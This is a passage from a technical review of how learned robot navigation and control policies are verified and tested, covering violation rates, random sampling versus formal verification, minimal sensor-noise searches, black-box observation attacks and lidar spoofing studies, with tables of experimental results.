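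If the goal can be further from the obstacle, the robot can reach the faults but may still avoid a collision. Suppose it stands 18 centimetres from a thin post, with the goal 70 centimetres behind the post. It moves forward, breaking the rule, and stops 13 centimetres from the post. At that point d + 0.5g is only 0.545, so it turns. Its corners are about 11 centimetres from its centre, so they clear the post. If the goal is 82 centimetres behind the post, the robot moves forward twice and ends up 8 centimetres away, with no room to turn.

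### Policies that never crashed in testing

Corsi and colleagues compared ordinary driving tests with verification in their grid world. An unsafe action there is a move into an occupied cell, so it causes a collision immediately.

They trained the policy from five random seeds and took five versions from each, 25 in total. Each version drove 500 episodes of 200 to 300 steps, or about 120,000 actions. It reached the goal in 91% to 95% of episodes and got stuck in endless loops in the rest. None of the 25 collided in these episodes, so a tester with only these results would have passed them all as safe.

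ProVe nevertheless found violations in every policy. The average violation rates for the five seeds ranged from 0.05% to 0.09%. When Corsi and colleagues started new runs near the violating inputs, 1.1% to 2.1% of them ended in a collision.

They conclude that verification finds inputs that even extensive random sampling cannot. The experiment doesn't support this, because the driving tests were not uniform draws from the input range. The obstacles and goals were random, but the policy's own actions determined which cells it visited and from which side it approached an obstacle.

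None of the 25 policies had a violation in the tests, so the tests were far from uniform sampling. At a violation rate of 0.05%, 120,000 uniform draws would contain 60 violations on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 10²⁶. The safety rule applies only next to an obstacle, so many of the steps may not count. But if only a tenth did, the average would still be six violations, and the chance of none would be about 0.25%.

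Uniform random sampling from the admissible set would have had a 95% chance of finding a violation within about 6,000 queries. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary driving can miss faults that matter, but it includes no test of random sampling over the inputs.

### Starting runs next to a violation

Corsi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated TurtleBot whose policy has 17 inputs and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. Policies that never collide are hard to train for this task, so they accepted any policy that collided in at most 3% of ordinary runs and reached the goal in at least 94%. They also started four of the policies near violations that ProVe had found in policy 0.

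| Policy | Collisions in ordinary runs | Violation rate | Collisions starting near its own violations | Collisions starting near policy 0's violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 1.4% | 23% | (same runs) |
| 1 | 1% | 1.9% | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.8% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.1% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.8% | 19% | 1% |

The last column shows how often policies 1 to 4 collided when they started in the same places as policy 0. They collided about as rarely as in ordinary runs. The starting places, though close to obstacles, were therefore not especially hard, and policy 0 crashed there because of its own faults. There was no such control for the other policies' violations.

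These results show that the unsafe actions can cause collisions, but not how often the robot would get into such situations by itself, because the experimenters placed it in them. Some of the 1% to 2% of ordinary runs that ended in a collision may have passed through the same regions, or those collisions may have had other causes.

Here too, a tester could have found violations by uniform sampling, without verification or access to the weights. At the lowest rate in the table, 0.8%, about 370 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Sampling could therefore have supplied starting points for the dangerous runs.

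Policies with higher violation rates did not reliably have more collisions near their violations. Policy 2 had twice the violation rate of policy 0 but slightly fewer collisions. In a second batch of only four policies, trained with an algorithm called TD3, the two measures did rise together, with violations going from 1.0% to 6.5% and nearby collisions from 12% to 34%.

### Reusing found inputs and retraining on them

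When a company replaces its navigation policy, testing the new one on the inputs that broke the old one gives weak evidence of safety, as the last column of the table shows. Policies 1 to 4 would have done well on a list of policy 0's faults, but each had a similar number of its own. In the grid world, the five best policies differed only in their random starting weights, yet their violations were concentrated in different parts of the grid.

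The locations of violations also change while a single policy is still learning. Corsi and colleagues mapped one grid-world policy's violations at intervals over its last 60 training updates, when its driving results hardly changed. The violation rate fell by more than two thirds in one cell at the left edge of the grid and rose elevenfold in another at the right edge.

Amir and colleagues saved five versions of each of their TurtleBot policies during training and checked whether each version could get stuck turning in one direction forever. In 52 training runs per algorithm, a later version had this fault when an earlier one didn't 21 times with DDQN, ten times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A clean result for one version therefore doesn't guarantee a clean result for the next, even if the only change is more training.

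A search procedure can transfer to a new policy better than the inputs it finds. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan and colleagues used recordings of one controller to learn how to disturb another controller on the same task. The disturbances were about as harmful as those learned from the target's own recordings, with a median ratio of 1.03 over 33 comparisons. Their program computes a new disturbance at every step of the target's run, whereas Corsi and colleagues reused fixed starting situations. This gives testers a reason to keep the search program and rerun it on each new policy.

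A policy can also be trained further from the violations a search finds, so that it practises the situations it gets wrong. Corsi and colleagues warn that this may only move the unsafe region elsewhere. Their evidence is indirect, because they saw the regions move during ordinary training and did not retrain on found violations. The ship policies of Müller and colleagues did improve after training on scenarios found by search, even when tested with a new search.

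Defence tests by Fan and colleagues show that such training can seem more effective than it is. They counted unsafe steps per episode for a simulated car that has to stay within a boundary. Under random noise, training on disturbed observations reduced the count from 48 to between 0.1 and 15. Under their own attack, it reduced the count from 97 to between 65 and 72. On a drone task, the training made the attack more harmful, raising the count from 66 to between 108 and 259. A developer who retrains a policy on failures found by one search should therefore test it with a different search.

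The size of the network may matter as well. Corsi and colleagues compared the average violation rates of the four best policies at each of four sizes:

| Hidden layers | Grid world | TurtleBot navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 32 neurons | 0.09% | 1.69% |
| 4 of 128 neurons | 0.12% | 2.14% |
| 4 of 256 neurons | 0.17% | 2.52% |
| 6 of 256 neurons | 0.20% | 4.59% |

They recommend small networks for safety-critical tasks. In the navigation task, the three smaller sizes differ by less than the spread among policies of the same size, so only the largest network clearly differs from the others. The type of neuron made no consistent difference.

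### Searching over several steps

A search could avoid the problem of unreachable inputs by covering a whole sequence of decisions. If a policy has d inputs and the search treats them as free at each of T steps, a grid with k values per input has

k^(dT)

points. For the nine-input TurtleBot policy and ten values per input, that is a billion points for one step, 10¹⁸ for two and 10¹⁰⁸ for twelve.

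Most of these sequences are impossible, because an obstacle that is half a metre away at one step can't vanish at the next. Each time the TurtleBot turns, it gets only one new lidar reading. Its distance to the goal stays the same, and the goal's angle changes by 30 degrees. A full circle of twelve turns therefore involves only 14 free numbers, which are the twelve lidar distances and the goal's angle and distance. A grid over these has 10¹⁴ points instead of 10¹⁰⁸.

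Amir and colleagues chose the spacing of the beams to make this possible, and gave their verification tool constraints linking successive readings. Checking whether a robot would alternate between right and left turns forever involves two decisions, and usually took minutes instead of seconds. Checks of twelve decisions usually took hours, and about 29% hit the twelve-hour limit. Only two of the 780 policies passed all the collision and loop checks.

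These multi-step checks cover only turning on the spot. A forward step is much harder to describe without a map, because the slanted beams then hit different points on the obstacles, at distances that depend on the obstacles' shapes. The constraints that work for loops therefore don't extend to a robot that drives several steps towards a wall.

A simulator handles forward steps without any such constraints. Suppose the search describes a scene with six numbers, such as the distance and angle of two walls and the two coordinates of the goal. A grid with ten values for each number has a million scenes, regardless of how long the runs last, so the total computation grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially. The robot also produces every input by driving, so each one is reachable if the starting scene is possible.

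The search can also control something that moves during the run. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) trained one simulated car to ram another. The attacking car earned 200 points for a collision and lost points at each step according to its distance from the target, so the score could guide its training even before its first hit. It needed about 890 training episodes to learn to hit a car with a learned policy, and the hits took 51 seconds of driving on average. For a car with a conventional planner, it needed 470 episodes, and the hits took 22 seconds on average.

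All the situations in these runs were reachable in the simulator, and the search needed no access to the target's weights. But as in the tests by Hanselmann and colleagues, some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. We can therefore use the times to compare how well the two controllers resist pursuit, but the times by themselves don't show that either controller has a fault.

Another approach starts from a collision and works backwards to find the earlier situations that lead to it. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applies this to networks that advise an aircraft when to turn. It finds that the aircraft can collide even assuming perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and advice that takes effect immediately.

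### The least sensor noise that causes a collision

For policies that are safe with accurate sensors, a tester may want to know how wrong the readings must be before the robot crashes. Krish and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, answer this with a search over sequences of actions:

1. Start from one collision and list the earlier situations from which each possible action would have led to it.
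2. For each of these situations, find the smallest sensor error that makes the policy choose that action. The error is zero if the policy would choose it anyway.
3. Score each sequence by the largest error it needs at any step, and extend the sequence with the lowest score.
4. Stop when a sequence reaches back to a safe situation.

The search always extends the sequence with the lowest score, so the first sequence it completes needs the least noise of any that ends in the chosen collision. The search can also run forwards from a chosen start, but it then needs a limit on the number of steps.

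Suppose a robot running the invented policy is 30 centimetres from a post, with the goal 20 centimetres behind the post, and an attacker can add the same error e to both readings. The policy moves the robot forward when d + 0.5g is above 0.6, and the error raises that sum by 1.5e.

| True d | True g | d + 0.5g | Error needed for FORWARD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 3.3 cm |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 8.3 cm |
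| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 13.3 cm |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 18.3 cm |

The attacker must deceive the robot four times in a row to make it drive forward at 15 centimetres, so this sequence's score is the largest of the four errors, 18.3 centimetres. An error at the first step alone would bring the robot only 5 centimetres closer, and the robot would turn at the next correct reading.

Searching over actions instead of readings leaves far fewer candidates to check. The TurtleBot has three actions, so ten steps give at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, while a grid with ten values for each reading has 10⁹⁰ points. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the search requires a model of how each action changes the situation.

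Krish and colleagues tested four systems. The smallest sensor error that caused a failure was 0.1% of each sensor's range for a moon lander, 0.6% for the aircraft advice system, 1.6% for cart-pole and 7.2% for two aircraft flying in formation. For the aircraft advice system, 0.6% is about 385 feet in the distance to the intruder and 2.3 degrees in each angle. The lander also crashed from many starting points without any noise, and the researchers excluded those starting points.

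No failure in any of the four systems came from noise at a single step. In the two aircraft tasks, most of the sequences needed noise at more than three quarters of the steps. Brief sensor glitches may therefore be much less dangerous than a steady error or a persistent attacker. But the search minimises the size of the error, not the number of steps with an error, so larger errors at fewer steps might also cause a failure.

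The guarantee behind the 0.6% figure applies to one chosen collision at a time, and the researchers sampled a limited set of collisions at fixed speeds. The figure therefore doesn't rule out other collisions at lower noise levels, which is why it is compatible with the earlier finding of collisions with perfect sensors. The researchers also used Bayesian optimisation to choose which collisions to analyse. It needed about 110 searches to get close to the lowest known value, compared with more than 200 for random choice, but did not reliably find the lowest value itself.

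The method needs the policy's weights, because step 2 uses a verification tool to prove that no smaller error would work. A tester without the weights could build the same tree and look for small errors by black-box search. Any collision found this way would really happen in the simulator, but a smaller error might also cause one.

One attack in the cart-pole test doesn't need the policy's weights. It trains a second network to choose the noise and rewards that network when the policy does badly. The attack first succeeded at 1.65% noise, just above the proven minimum of 1.6%, but needed 2.5% to succeed every time. Two attacks that use the policy's gradients first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%.

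The search also requires a fixed list of actions, so for the formation task the researchers replaced a continuous-control policy with one that chose among 16 actions. When they fed the harmful readings to the original policy, the aircraft came close to each other but never collided. Inputs that break a simplified version of a robot may therefore not break the real one.

### Rare situations, tampered sensors and physical robots

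A harmful reading can be an accurate one that the robot receives in an unusual place, or one that someone has altered. In the first case, the collision depends on the room, and a tester can reproduce it by arranging obstacles. In the second, the room may be ordinary, but the attacker must be able to produce the error and usually sustain it.

Learned navigation policies have collided on physical robots with unaltered sensors. Amir and colleagues recreated some of their findings on a real TurtleBot and confirmed that policies with violations collided or got stuck in loops. They do not report how many findings they tried or how many failed to reproduce, so the share of violations that occur on the real robot is unknown. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues ran policies on a real TurtleBot3 without any tampering, and these collided in about a quarter of runs, although no search had chosen the situations.

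Fan and colleagues ran the clearest test of altered readings, using their small wheeled robot. Besides the attack that uses the policy's gradients, they built a version that needs neither the weights nor any test queries. It uses recordings of normal driving and practice in the same task to learn a substitute policy, a model of the robot's motion and a measure of danger.

| Disturbance, all of the same size | Runs that left the track |
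| --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 |
| Two simpler attacks using the same substitute policy | 10 of 25 |
| Full attack without access to the policy | 17 of 19 |
| Full attack with the policy's gradients | 5 of 5 |

Half of the runs under the full black-box attack lasted no more than about 93 steps. Only five runs used random noise, but the contrast with 17 of 19 is too large to be chance. The attack changed the image in software after the camera took it, not the physical scene, so the experiment shows what someone who controls the robot's computer could do. The robot failed by leaving a track, not by hitting an obstacle.

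Others have tampered with real lidar sensors by firing lasers at them. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres for three common programs that estimate a ground vehicle's position from lidar. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a laser on a motorised turntable tracked a lidar on a rig resembling a mobile robot, and the attack succeeded in almost every trial against three such programs. Both attacks corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its position, but neither paper shows a learned policy steering into an obstacle.

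In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on sensor attacks and stress that an attack that succeeds against a single component does not guarantee physical harm. Other sensors may outweigh the false reading, or it may not last long enough to change the vehicle's path. They exclude systems in which one network does all the driving. A mapless policy has fewer intermediate steps that could filter out an error, so it may be easier to mislead than the systems they reviewed.

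They also note that fake objects closer than 5 metres are difficult to create against modern lidars. The TurtleBot policy uses lidar readings only up to one metre. A fake object also usually makes a vehicle brake or turn, while the TurtleBot must drive towards a real obstacle to break its collision rules. An attacker would have to hide that obstacle or find a false reading elsewhere that makes the policy choose FORWARD. None of these physical experiments used a laser to make a learned navigation policy cause a collision.
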